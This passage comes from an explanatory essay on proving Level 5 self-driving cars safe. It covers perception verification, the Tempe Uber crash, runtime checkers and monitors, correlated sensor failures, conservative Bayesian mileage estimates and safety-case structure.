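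The proof also starts from the network's answer on the original image, right or wrong. If the network mistakes a crouching child for a litter bin, a verifier may be able to prove that the network will keep making that mistake under every small change to the image. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) notes that verification remains limited to local robustness, and that nobody can give a global guarantee that a network is correct. Developers can use these proofs to rule out one kind of fragility around the images they have tested, but they need other evidence that the network will recognise pedestrians who don't appear in those images.

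### How changing labels led to a death in Tempe

Perception can also fail after the sensors have detected a person. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described such a failure in its 2019 report on the Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, which killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crossing. The car was travelling at about 45 mph and detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 110 metres away.

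| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, though now partly in the car's lane |
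| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Whenever the label changed, the software ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path. Without that history, it treated her as stationary, although she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to consider people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The car was about 50 metres from the pedestrian 2.6 seconds before impact. With a half-second delay and braking of 8 metres per second squared, it could have stopped in 35 metres. When the software detected the danger, it waited another second before braking, because Uber had added a delay to avoid braking for false alarms. The car hit her at 39 mph. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the supervisor's failure to watch the road, but a Level 5 car has no supervisor to intervene.

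Testing the network on single images might not have revealed this fault, since "bicycle" is a fairly reasonable label for a woman pushing one. The harm came from what the software did when labels changed. That part is ordinary code, and engineers can write a precise requirement for it: an object must keep its history when its label changes. They could prove that a tracker meets this requirement, but it is harder to write one for the network.

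### Requirements for the network and its data

Developers can specify how often the network may miss a pedestrian, and what data they must use to train and test it, even if they cannot specify what a pedestrian looks like. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, organises this work into six stages. Engineers define the network's role in the car, set its safety requirements, assemble the data, train the network, verify it, and put it into the vehicle. At each stage they collect evidence and add to the safety argument.

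Suppose the car must stop for anyone on a crossing. The engineers might derive a requirement that the network miss no more than one in 10,000 pedestrians within 50 metres, and locate the rest to within half a metre. They would then require the data to include people of different heights and skin colours, in different clothes and postures, partly hidden, in rain and at night. Following AMLAS, they would show that the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. A separate team should withhold some of the data from the people training the network, so that they cannot tune it to the test.

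To support a miss rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the network would have to detect about 30,000 test pedestrians without a miss. If the engineers want the same assurance for each of 20 groups, such as wheelchair users or children at dusk, they need 600,000 in total. This is feasible, and far cheaper than counting deaths. But the result applies only to people like those in the test data. To be complete, the data must cover the conditions in which the car will drive, and a Level 5 developer can't reduce those conditions to a short list.

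ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, brings similar ideas into the vehicle industry's own rules. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It extends ISO 26262, which deals with broken parts, and ISO 21448, which deals with misjudged scenes, to components that use AI. The specification covers requirements, datasets, testing, monitoring in service and the argument that connects them. The developer still has to set and justify the acceptable miss rate.

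According to *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026), researchers have applied methods of this kind to a pedestrian emergency braking system and to the part of Baidu's Apollo autopilot that predicts how other road users will move. The resulting documents let a reviewer find a weak dataset, or a group of people missing from the data, before the car is deployed. However, a developer can follow every stage and still have a network that fails to detect someone.

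### Simple checks on a complicated system

Another approach is to assume that the networks will sometimes be wrong and add a small, verifiable checker to catch dangerous mistakes. The Boeing 777 similarly has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one, based on the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within safe limits. This is harder to do in a car because a supervisor that enforces the RSS rules still gets its list of objects from the networks.

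*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond et al., 2021) argues that a checker with its own perception cannot have all three of the properties it needs: being simple enough to verify, preventing collisions in a wide range of conditions, and not braking without good reason. For example, a lidar checker that brakes whenever 10% of the laser points come back from nearby will stop for falling snow on an empty road, but will miss a motorcycle that fills less than 10% of the view. With a threshold of 90%, it will miss far more. Software that can tell snow from motorcycles would solve this, but might be too complicated to verify.

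Their solution, Certified Control, makes the main system do the difficult work and prove its conclusion. The main system removes the snow and sends the checker a "certificate", a selection of laser points that shows the lane to be clear. The lidar signs its measurements cryptographically, so the main system can choose among them but cannot invent any. The checker then tests three things:

- every point lies beyond the car's stopping distance
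- the points stretch across the whole width and height of the lane
- the gaps between neighbouring points are small

Each point marks the end of an unobstructed line from the sensor, so any object wider and taller than the largest gaps between points would have blocked some of those lines. The main system cannot mask an obstacle by deleting the points that fell on it, because that would leave a hole among the remaining points.

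The checker had 32 lines of code, while the software that produced the certificate had 2,162, including libraries. Jackson and colleagues proved the checker's code correct by hand and used an automatic solver, Z3, to confirm the geometric argument for up to 100 laser points. They tested the system on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti to represent snow and plastic cables to represent fallen branches. The checker let the car drive through the confetti, and blocked the car when they altered the main software to ignore the cables.

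That demonstrates the principle well, but it gives no failure rate for a real car. The guarantee does not cover tall, thin objects that fit between the points, and the checker cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. In very heavy snow, too few points would remain for a certificate, so the car would have to stop. A Level 5 car must keep driving in snow that people still drive through.

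Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, use lidar without any input from the main system. They start from the observation that a car can avoid an object without knowing what it is, provided it knows that something solid is there and how far away it is. They analyse an existing algorithm that separates the ground from obstacles by the slope between neighbouring laser points, which lie level with each other on a flat road but one above the other on the back of a lorry.

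A laser beam that leaves a sensor at height h, pointing down at angle ξ, is at this height when it has travelled a horizontal distance D:

H = h − D × tan ξ

With the sensor 2.18 metres above the road, a beam angled down at 4 degrees is 9 centimetres above the road at a distance of 30 metres, and a beam angled down at 3 degrees is 61 centimetres above it. Both beams will hit an upright obstacle there that is at least 61 centimetres tall. According to the theorem, the algorithm always detects an obstacle hit by two beams, and detects one hit by a single beam if a further condition is met. The real sensor has 64 beams spread over 20 degrees, and it was certain to detect obstacles at least half a metre tall at every distance up to 75 metres.

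The theorem has assumptions that a reviewer can understand and check. The beams must return to the sensor, and they may not in fog, rain, dust or smoke, or from surfaces that are transparent or extremely reflective. The obstacle must be wide enough to catch a beam, about 17 centimetres at 75 metres. A beam must also return from the road in front of the obstacle, so obstacles closer than 6.7 metres need other sensors.

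Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather recordings from Waymo's public dataset, which contained 7,565 sightings of obstacles that the car might have hit. An automatic comparison with human-drawn labels passed 7,402 sightings and flagged the other 163 as possible misses. The researchers examined those 163 by hand and concluded that none was a real miss. In 153 cases the label was larger than the object or in the wrong place, and in the other 10 the algorithm had split one vehicle in two.

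Zero misses in 7,565 sightings would show, at 95% confidence, a miss rate below about one in 2,500. The true bound is weaker, because many sightings were of the same object in successive frames and the researchers were judging their own method. The label errors also matter for any developer who tests a network on labelled data, because labels that are wrong 2% of the time cannot support a claimed miss rate of one in 10,000 unless somebody rechecks every case where the network and the labels disagree.

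A checker like this might have helped in Tempe. Herzberg was partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 28 metres away. If the checker had braked half a second later, at 8 metres per second squared, the car would have hit her at about 22 mph instead of 39. The checker would also have had to avoid braking for steam and plastic bags, and the Waymo test did not measure false alarms. *Perception Simplex* (2022), by the same researchers, extends the idea to avoiding collisions when the main system fails to detect an obstacle.

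### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

Developers can also fit a monitor that warns when the network receives input unlike its training data. Some monitors measure the network's confidence. Others measure how far its internal response to an image is from its responses to the training images. Still others use a second network, trained to reconstruct familiar scenes, and warn when the reconstruction is poor. Another kind of monitor checks whether the output makes sense. Jackson and colleagues mention systems that would reject the conclusion that a mailbox is crossing the street.

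False alarms limit what such a monitor can do. If it examines 10 images a second and raises a false alarm on one image in 100,000, it will raise one every 2.8 hours. The earlier estimate, based on invented test data, was that a car meets an unlisted kind of situation once every 200,000 miles, or about 6,700 hours at 30 mph. The monitor would raise about 2,400 false alarms in that time. Stopping the car for each one would create more danger than it removed, so the developer would have to choose a milder response, such as slowing down a little, or make the monitor less sensitive.

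A monitor may also flag unusual but harmless inputs, such as a new style of billboard, and miss dangerous ones that look ordinary, such as a child in a grey coat against a grey wall. Networks can assign high confidence to wrong answers about images unlike any they were trained on, so low confidence is an unreliable warning. This difficulty underlies Tom Dietterich's objection to "provably safe" cars.

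At Level 4, an alarm from the monitor can mean that the car has left its operational design domain (ODD) and should pull over. A Level 5 car is supposed to cope with almost everything that sets off the alarm. The monitor still helps the developer choose which recordings to study and add to the training data, but it can support only a small part of the safety argument.

### The misses that two sensors share

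Fitting separate sensors, each with its own software, seems to offer a way around all this. But the earlier figure of one joint miss in 100 million, for two sensors that each miss one object in 10,000, holds only if their misses are unrelated. Engineers often allow for shared causes with a simple formula. If p is the chance that either system misses an object, and β is the share of misses they have in common, then

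chance that both miss = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p at 1/10,000 and β at 1%, the first term is one in a million and the second about one in 100 million. Sharing 1% of misses therefore makes both systems about 100 times more likely to miss at once than if their misses were independent. A third sensor system with the same shared weakness would barely help, because it would fail at the same moments as the other two.

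The systems need not share a fault for this to happen. It is enough that some conditions are difficult for both. Suppose 1% of encounters take place in fog, where each system misses one object in 200, and that each misses one in 20,000 the rest of the time. The average for each is still about one in 10,000. Even if their misses are unrelated within each kind of weather, the chance that both miss is

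0.01 × (1/200)² + 0.99 × (1/20,000)² ≈ 1 in 4 million

which is 25 times the figure obtained by multiplying the averages. Nearly all of it comes from the fog, where both miss one object in 40,000. A Level 4 developer could exclude fog and be left with one in 400 million, but a Level 5 developer has to accept the worse figure or improve the sensors.

Using different kinds of sensor makes it less likely that they will all fail together. Lidar works in the dark, and radar works much better than cameras in fog, although its picture is coarser. A low sun can dazzle two cameras at once, so adding radar helps more than adding another camera. But different sensors may still share a power supply, a computer or a dirty windscreen. Their neural networks may also have been trained on data from the same journeys, labelled by the same people. If that data includes no mobility scooters in snow, both networks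 may fail to recognise one.

Separate teams may not make independent mistakes either. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same program and ran a million tests on each version. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because the programmers tended to make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

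A developer who claims independence therefore has to show it. To demonstrate with 95% confidence that the lidar shares no more than 1% of the camera's misses, the developer needs about 300 camera misses with none shared, which takes 3 million encounters. Demonstrating a joint miss rate of one in 100 million takes 30,000 camera misses, again with none shared, or 300 million encounters. The developer may also undercount shared misses, because the log shows an empty road when both systems miss somebody. Engineers can recover some of these cases, such as a man whom both systems missed at 60 metres and found at 20. They may never learn about a man who stepped back onto the pavement before either system found him.

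### When one network does the driving

These methods mostly depend on the software being divided into separate parts. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022) describes a system of this kind built by Five, a British company. One part detects objects, another predicts where they will go, and a third plans the car's path. For one version of the prediction part, the engineers used decision trees learned from recorded traffic. Because the trees work with named quantities rather than pixels, the engineers could translate them into logic and check them with a solver. They tested the planner on simulated objects with errors that imitated those of the real perception software.

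In an end-to-end system, a single network turns sensor data directly into steering and braking. It may never produce a list of objects, so engineers have no miss rate to measure or prediction to check. If the car brakes late for a cyclist, they will struggle to find out whether the network failed to detect her or wrongly predicted that she would stop. Jackson and colleagues recognised that their method conflicts with such designs, because the method assumes that developers can logically justify how the main system works.

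Vision-language-action models take in camera images and instructions in ordinary language, and produce driving commands with an explanation in words. This creates new hazards, because a passenger might tell the car to reverse while a child is behind it, or to overtake before a bend, and the model might carry out the instruction.

Yu and colleagues propose RAISE, a method for building safety cases for these models. The analyst considers each instruction in ordinary situations, such as waiting at a junction, changing lane or reversing, and works out when obeying it would be dangerous. The analyst then structures the argument with two templates, one to show that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one to show that it carries out safe ones. The second template is needed because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first.

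They applied the method to SimLingo, a camera-based research model that drives in the CARLA simulator. The resulting case covers a hazard that older methods do not address, and a reviewer can see which situations it includes. But one of its goals is that SimLingo processes the camera's information properly, the same claim that nobody can fully specify for a separate perception network. Evidence from a simulator can support that goal only for simulated streets. The model's explanations may reassure passengers, as Yu and colleagues suggest, but they are also weak evidence, because a sentence such as "I am slowing for the cyclist" does not establish that the car slowed because of the cyclist.

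Companies that build end-to-end systems, such as Wayve and Tesla, reply that the divisions make cars drive worse. A list of objects might record a woman at the kerb as "pedestrian, stationary" and omit that she is glancing over her shoulder at the traffic. A single network can learn to use that glance. On this view, a developer should judge the car by how it drives, using huge numbers of simulated and real tests of the whole system, because an error on an internal list hurts passengers or pedestrians only if it affects what the car does.

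Tests of the whole car can reveal failures that arise between components, such as the lost history in Tempe, which separate tests could miss. Waymo's low injury rate also shows that a car can drive well even if nobody has proved its networks correct. But collecting evidence about rare failures this way is slow. Retraining a single end-to-end network can also change any part of the car's behaviour, so engineers have to show again that the car still stops at red lights. If they retrain only a separate pedestrian detector, they can keep much of their evidence about the planner.

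An end-to-end developer can recover some of what dividing the system into modules provides. The lidar check by Bansal and colleagues needs only the car's intended path, so it could run beside any network and brake for solid objects in that path. It would not stop a car from ignoring a police officer's signal or driving too fast past a child who has not yet left the pavement.

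## Combining proofs, tests and miles into one probability

Suppose a developer has proved the car's braking rules, tested it in simulation and driven it for 50 million miles without a death. None of these is enough by itself, because the proof covers only part of the car, the simulator may be wrong, and 50 million miles is far short of the 275 million needed. But together the three ought to justify more confidence than the miles alone.

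Bayesian statistics can combine proofs, tests and miles. Before counting the miles, the developer states how probable it is that the car is safe, then uses the miles to update that probability. The answer is also closer to what a regulator wants to know. In the Bayesian sense, 95% confidence means a 95% probability, given everything known, that the car's death rate is below the limit, whereas classical confidence describes how hard the test would have been for a bad car to pass.

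An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible death rate. Nobody has evidence that detailed, so statisticians often choose a convenient curve. An even prior treats every rate from zero to one death per mile as equally likely. It requires about 275 million death-free miles for 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to express ignorance, puts more weight on low rates and requires only about 176 million. The choice of curve therefore changes the requirement by about 100 million miles, yet neither curve describes what anyone believes about cars. The even prior, for example, implies a 99% probability that the car kills people more often than once every 100 miles.

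In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor states only the few things that the evidence supports, rather than a full prior curve, then considers every prior that fits them and uses the one that gives the lowest confidence. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) applies this approach to safety-critical software, and argues that claims about safety are rarely certain and that expert judgement will always play a part. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) adapts the method to self-driving cars, which are expected to fail sometimes. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends it to new cities and new software.

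### The inputs and the least favourable prior

The assessor supplies three inputs:

| Input | Symbol | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering goal: the death rate the developers aimed for | ε | 1.09 per 10 billion miles, 100 times better than human drivers |
| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | θ | 90% |
| Best achievable rate: the lowest death rate any car could have | ℓ | 1 per million billion miles |

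The best achievable rate is above zero because a tyre can burst on a motorway even if the software is perfect.

Let x be the car's unknown death rate per mile and p the limit it has to meet, here the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. After k deaths in n miles, the probability that the car meets the limit is

P(x ≤ p) = ∫₀ᵖ xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(x) / ∫₀¹ xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(x)

where F is the prior. The term xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ measures how well a death rate of x would explain the record. The top line adds this up over the acceptable rates and the bottom line over all of them.

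Infinitely many priors fit the three inputs. Zhao and colleagues proved that confidence is lowest under a prior that puts probability θ on a single rate that meets the goal and the remaining 1 − θ on a single rate that exceeds the limit.

To see why, imagine a sceptic who accepts the inputs but arranges everything else to damage the claim. If there have been no deaths, the sceptic puts the 10% doubt on a car only just worse than the limit, because that is the unacceptable car most likely to get through the test without killing anyone. The other 90% goes on a car that only just meets the goal, since a better car would explain the clean record even more easily. Nothing goes between the goal and the limit, because a car there would count as acceptable. The formula then becomes

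confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

### 69 million miles or 476 million

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. Prior confidence of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and the required 95% is odds of 19 to 1, so the miles have to multiply the odds by 19/9, or 2.11. Driving n miles without a death multiplies them by about e^((p − ε)n), which gives

n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) = 0.747 / (0.0000000109 − 0.000000000109) ≈ 69 million miles

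If the prior confidence is only 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9 and have to rise by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. The same formula gives the other rows of this table:

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Death-free miles for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
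| 95% | None |

RAND's classical figure of 275 million miles is about what a developer with 50% prior confidence would need.

Starting from 90% confidence does reduce the miles required, but those miles add little to the result. A car exactly as dangerous as human drivers would cover 69 million miles without a death 47% of the time, so it could easily pass the test by luck. Passing raises confidence from the 90% held before any driving to 95%, so a regulator who doubts the first figure has no reason to accept the second.

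The developer does not gain much from setting such an ambitious goal. The distance rises from 69 million miles to only 76 million with 90% confidence that the car is ten times safer than human drivers, and to 137 million with 90% confidence that it is twice as safe. A developer who can defend a more modest goal better should use it. But CBI never supports a claim that the car is safer than the goal, however far it drives.

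### What a death costs

Zhao and colleagues also calculated how far a car must drive for 95% confidence in a stated limit if people have died along the way:

| Method | Limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, after 1 death | Limit of 8.72 deaths per billion miles, after 43 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 243 million miles | 4.97 billion miles |
| Even prior | 1.15 billion | 6.40 billion |
| Jeffreys prior | 948 million | 6.33 billion |
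| CBI with 90% prior confidence | 3.88 billion | 78.9 billion |

The mileages in the classical row are low partly because they are for proving an easier claim. They match RAND's formula for showing that a car with the stated death rate is better than human drivers, whose rate is 10.9 deaths per billion miles. A classical test of the limit itself would need about as many miles as the even prior. CBI needs more than three times that distance after one death and twelve times after 43.

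The reason is that after a death the sceptic can choose a different prior. The sceptic now assigns the 90% to a car with the best achievable fatality rate, instead of one that just meets the goal. Such a car would almost never kill anybody, so the death is strong evidence that the car belongs to the remaining 10% and misses the goal. A single death raises the distance needed to support the claim that the car is at least as safe as human drivers from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion, while the classical figure rises only to about 435 million.

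The required mileage depends heavily on the best achievable rate, or floor, which in the example is one death in 300 years of all American driving. If the assessor could justify a floor of one thousandth of the human rate, the 1.56 billion miles would fall to about 700 million. A higher floor is clearly right if the record includes deaths that other drivers caused, since no software can always prevent them. With the example's inputs, the two known deaths in Waymo's 271 million miles would reduce confidence almost to zero, even though Waymo's death rate is below the human rate. The assessor has to leave deaths caused by other drivers out of the comparison or choose a floor that allows for them.

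### Moving to a new city or a new version

The calculation so far assumes that the software and the kind of roads stay the same. But a Level 5 car will receive updates for years and will drive in places its developer never tested. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, observe that after such a change assessors tend to reuse all of the old evidence, which can be reckless, or none of it, which wastes information.

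CBI offers something in between. The assessor adds a fourth input, φ, which is the confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one (or the new city no more dangerous than the old). Zhao and colleagues proved that the least favourable prior then has three points. With 90% confidence that the old version meets its goal and 99% confidence that the new one is no worse, they are:

| Old version | New version | Probability |
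|---|---|---|
| Just meets the goal | Just meets the goal | θ + φ − 1 = 89% |
| Just worse than the limit | Just worse than the limit | 1 − θ = 10% |
| Best achievable | Just worse than the limit | 1 − φ = 1% |

Clean miles on the old version make the second row less likely, but not the third, because an almost perfect old version would have produced the same record. Only miles on the new version can make the third row less likely.

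Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs 19 million. At 80% it needs about 170 million according to the paper, or 177 million if worked out exactly from its formula. That is more than the 69 million the old version needed starting from zero, because the 90% confidence applied only to the old version. The only support for the new version is that it is probably no worse than one that was probably good. If the developer has direct evidence about the new version, such as a fresh proof or a full set of tests, the assessor should use that as well.

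A company that updated its software monthly and logged miles at Waymo's recent rate would replace each version before it had driven even the 19 million miles. Doubt also accumulates with each update. If each of twelve monthly updates has an independent 99% chance of being no worse than the version before it, the chance that none of them made the car worse is about 89%.

The 99% figure is hard to justify. A developer relying only on its past record would need about 300 harmless updates in a row. Zhao and colleagues warn that a general trend of improvement does not show that the latest update is an improvement, and a sharp rise in the failure rate would go unnoticed until the next failure. Betschinske and colleagues add that even a small change to software can alter its behaviour enough that old evidence no longer represents it.

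A very long clean record for the old version can increase the miles the new version needs. With 80% confidence that the new version is no worse, it needs the fewest miles, about 161 million, when the old version has driven about 360 million. The requirement then rises, reaching about 258 million when the old version has driven 10 billion miles without a death. A car that just met the goal would have only a one-in-three chance of such a record, while an almost perfect car would be nearly certain to achieve it. The record is therefore evidence that the old version was almost perfect, and under the least favourable prior, that is the case in which the new version is unacceptable. With 99% confidence, the effect appears much later. The new version needs no miles if the old one has driven between about 93 million and 14 billion, but beyond that it needs some again.

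This is logical, because "no worse than the old version" is a harder standard to meet if the old version was nearly perfect. But few assessors would believe that an update made a nearly perfect car unacceptable. If they have evidence against that possibility, they should add it as another input.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues take a similar approach to a car that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. They assume prior confidence in each season separately. They support 90% confidence that summer is no worse by noting that difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. In their example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. They leave software updates to future work.

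Going from winter to summer is easier than the reverse. A Level 5 developer will often have to move to harder conditions, such as from Phoenix to Norway or from dry roads to ice, and could hardly claim that the new conditions are no worse. If the developer were 50% confident in that claim, the car in the example would need about 303 million new miles, more than the classical test requires with no prior evidence. At 10% or less, the method gives no confidence in the car's safety however far it drives. The developer would have to assess driving on ice almost from the beginning.

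### When the cautious answer is not cautious

The word "conservative" can mislead, because the least favourable prior depends on the question. The prior that gives the lowest confidence that a limit is met differs from the one that gives the highest expected death rate. Zhao and colleagues show that using one in place of the other gives results that are too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, describe CBI as conservative only in a relative sense. How conservative a result is also depends on the statistical model and on what the assessor observed.

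Poor records can also make the combined probability misleading. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes, and can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. If the monitor never fails, it doesn't matter whether the log distinguishes the two kinds of failure. But if it makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake, an assessor who takes the type of mistake into account would need about 10 trillion more correct decisions to return to 95% confidence, compared with about 10 billion for one who ignores it.

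In another version of the example, no number of correct decisions is enough, because the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor would never make one of the two types of mistake. A single mistake of that type then counts overwhelmingly against the monitor. When the log does not record the type of mistake, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every possible combination of mistakes and keeping the lowest result. They also discuss an earlier comparison by Popov, in which CBI was sometimes more optimistic than a model that treated a car's operating modes separately. A record that pools driving on dry roads with driving in snow could mislead an assessor in the same way.

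The formulas also treat every mile as an independent trial, like a coin toss. Salako and Muhammad found that if the assessor has some doubt about this, a growing record of miles without failure at first raises confidence but eventually drives it down to zero. A very long run of successes may mean only that easy conditions persisted, such as those of an Arizona summer.

### Where could an honest 90% come from?

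The result depends on the prior confidence, and so far nobody has shown how to justify 90% for a goal this strict. Zhao and colleagues called this an unsolved problem in 2019. They suggest counting how many similar systems that went through similar verification proved free of dangerous faults after long use. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues consider the related case of a new system that people think is better than the one it replaces. They note that arguments from older systems are harder to make for software than for mechanical parts.

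No such history exists for Level 5 cars. To support a 90% probability that a new car meets the goal from past projects alone, at 95% confidence, a developer would need 29 comparable cars that had all met it. Showing that just one of them was 100 times safer than human drivers would take about 27.5 billion miles without a death.

A mathematical proof can justify high confidence in its conclusion, but the assessor has to subtract every doubt about whether the conclusion applies to the real car. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the proof-checking software is wrong, 2% that the model does not match the car, 3% that the specification omits something important, and 5% that the assumptions about sensors and roads fail too often. The chance that at least one of these problems exists is at most 10.1%, even if they are related, which leaves at least 89.9% confidence that the conclusion applies to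 the car. These figures are invented, and each real figure would need its own evidence. The total also does not account for causes of death missing from the list.

Doubt about whether the proof's assumptions hold is the hardest to keep small. Suppose the road is more slippery than the proof assumes on one mile in a million, and one in a thousand of those miles ends in a death. These slippery roads alone would then cause nine times as many deaths as the goal allows, and a Level 5 developer cannot keep the car off them.

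Zhao and colleagues put most hope in simple safety monitors without machine learning, which engineers can verify by established methods. If the main software alone would cause a death every 10 million miles, the monitor would have to prevent all but about one in 900 of those deaths. The lidar check by Bansal and colleagues came close to that standard, but only for solid obstacles in clear weather. A monitor's success also depends on how the main software fails, which can change with every update.

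An assessor who lacks hard evidence can ask experts. Salako and Muhammad describe formal methods in which experts consider possible successes and failures and say how surprised they would be by each. American nuclear risk assessments have used such methods. The methods make expert judgement open to inspection and less prone to bias, but they cannot reveal a "true" prior probability. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as reminders that even a thorough assessment before operation can be badly wrong.

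Betschinske and colleagues conclude that no standard method exists for turning such knowledge into a prior, so developers should use an even one, which brings the distance back to 275 million miles. Strigini (2021), in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, rejects the related advice to stop making up numbers and invest in good design instead. He has a point, since a regulator who approves a car because of its design is also judging that it is probably safe, but without stating the probability. However, a number that determines whether the car needs 69 million miles or 476 million should not come from the company that pays for the driving. At a minimum, the assessor should show the result for every value that a reasonable expert might defend.

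For now, 90% confidence that a Level 5 car is 100 times safer than human drivers looks indefensible. The method is easier to justify for parts of the car and for more frequent failures. If engineers are 90% confident that a component fails less than once in 10,000 miles, about 830 miles without a failure give 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 miles. The classical method needs about 3,000. Engineers can then keep testing to find out whether the component meets the 10,000-mile target. After enough such cases, an assessor would know how often engineers are right when they say they are 90% confident.

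### Deciding how far to drive next

A developer can also ask a more limited question: is the car likely to get through its next stretch of driving without killing anyone? If all that is known is that the car has driven some distance without a death, Littlewood and Strigini's old result gives only about even odds that it will drive the same distance again without one. With 90% prior confidence that the car meets the goal of no more than one death per 9 billion miles, Salako and Muhammad's formula raises this to at least 97%, provided that the distance is short compared with 9 billion miles.

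Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose a staged release in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*. The developer starts with so little driving that the risk is acceptable even under the least favourable prior, then uses each stage completed safely to justify more driving in the next.

The first stage is the most dangerous, because the 10% doubt could apply to a car that kills somebody almost at once. For this stage, Strigini (2025) recommends a weaker "backup" claim that the assessor can hold with more confidence. If the assessor is 99.9% sure that the car is no more than ten times as dangerous as human drivers, the worst-case chance of a death in the first million miles falls from about 10% to about 1%. The backup claim matters less later, because clean miles rule out the most dangerous cars.

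Other road users still bear the risk if the prior confidence was misplaced, and nobody asked them to accept it. The plan also depends on the developer keeping the early fleet small, because a million cars, each driving 12,000 miles a year, would cover that first million miles in about 45 minutes.

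## Writing the safety case and attacking it

A figure such as 95% confidence depends on judgements about proofs, sensors and test roads. The developer sets these out in a safety case, because a reviewer needs to see them before accepting the figure. Other industries have written safety cases for decades. Lieu (2021), presenting the approach of the driverless truck company Aurora, traces the practice in the oil industry to the inquiry into Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform where 167 people died in 1988.

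### Drawing the argument as a tree

Many authors use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing an argument as a tree of boxes. The top box holds a goal, the claim the author wants to establish. Below it, a strategy shows how the author divides that claim into smaller ones. The author keeps dividing until evidence, such as a test report or a checked proof, can directly support each of the smallest claims. Boxes at the side hold assumptions and context, such as the definition of a term.

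For a Level 5 car sold in the United States, the top claim might be:

*Version 12 of the car is acceptably safe wherever and whenever a typically skilled person could reasonably drive in the United States.*

The context would define "acceptably safe", for instance as no more than one death per 300 million miles, with separate limits for snow and for people outside the car. It would also identify the exact hardware and software that make up version 12. The strategy might be to argue separately about decisions, perception, unlisted situations and monitoring (the figures are illustrative):

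| Branch | Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | The car never causes a collision with anything it has detected | A machine-checked proof of the rules for following, merging and crossing | The car brakes at least as well as the proof requires, on every surface |
| Perception | The car misses no more than one in 10,000 pedestrians up to 50 metres ahead | Tests on 600,000 pedestrians in 20 groups, with no misses | The people in the tests resemble those on the roads |
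| Unlisted situations | Situations missing from the hazard list cause no more than one death per 3 billion miles | A count of new situations in fresh recordings, and tests of the car's fallback | The recordings cover the places and seasons in which customers drive |
| Monitoring | The developer will notice if any other claim stops being true, and will act in time | Trials of the reporting system | The car records dangerous events even if its software misses them |

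A reviewer could accept every row and still reject the top claim. Suppose the car has to brake for a pedestrian once every 1,000 miles and misses one pedestrian in 10,000. It then misses one every 10 million miles. If one miss in ten is fatal, the car kills a pedestrian every 100 million miles, which is three times the rate allowed for the whole car. The perception claim would be true but too weak to support the claim above it.

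It also helps to separate claims about reducing risk from claims about why anyone should believe them, a distinction that *Toward a Harmonized Approach* adopts from earlier work. "The car brakes for pedestrians" is about risk, while "the people who labelled the test images were accurate" is about confidence. If an author mixes the two, readers may get through pages about careful procedures without noticing that nobody has shown how the car avoids a particular hazard.

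### What the frameworks require

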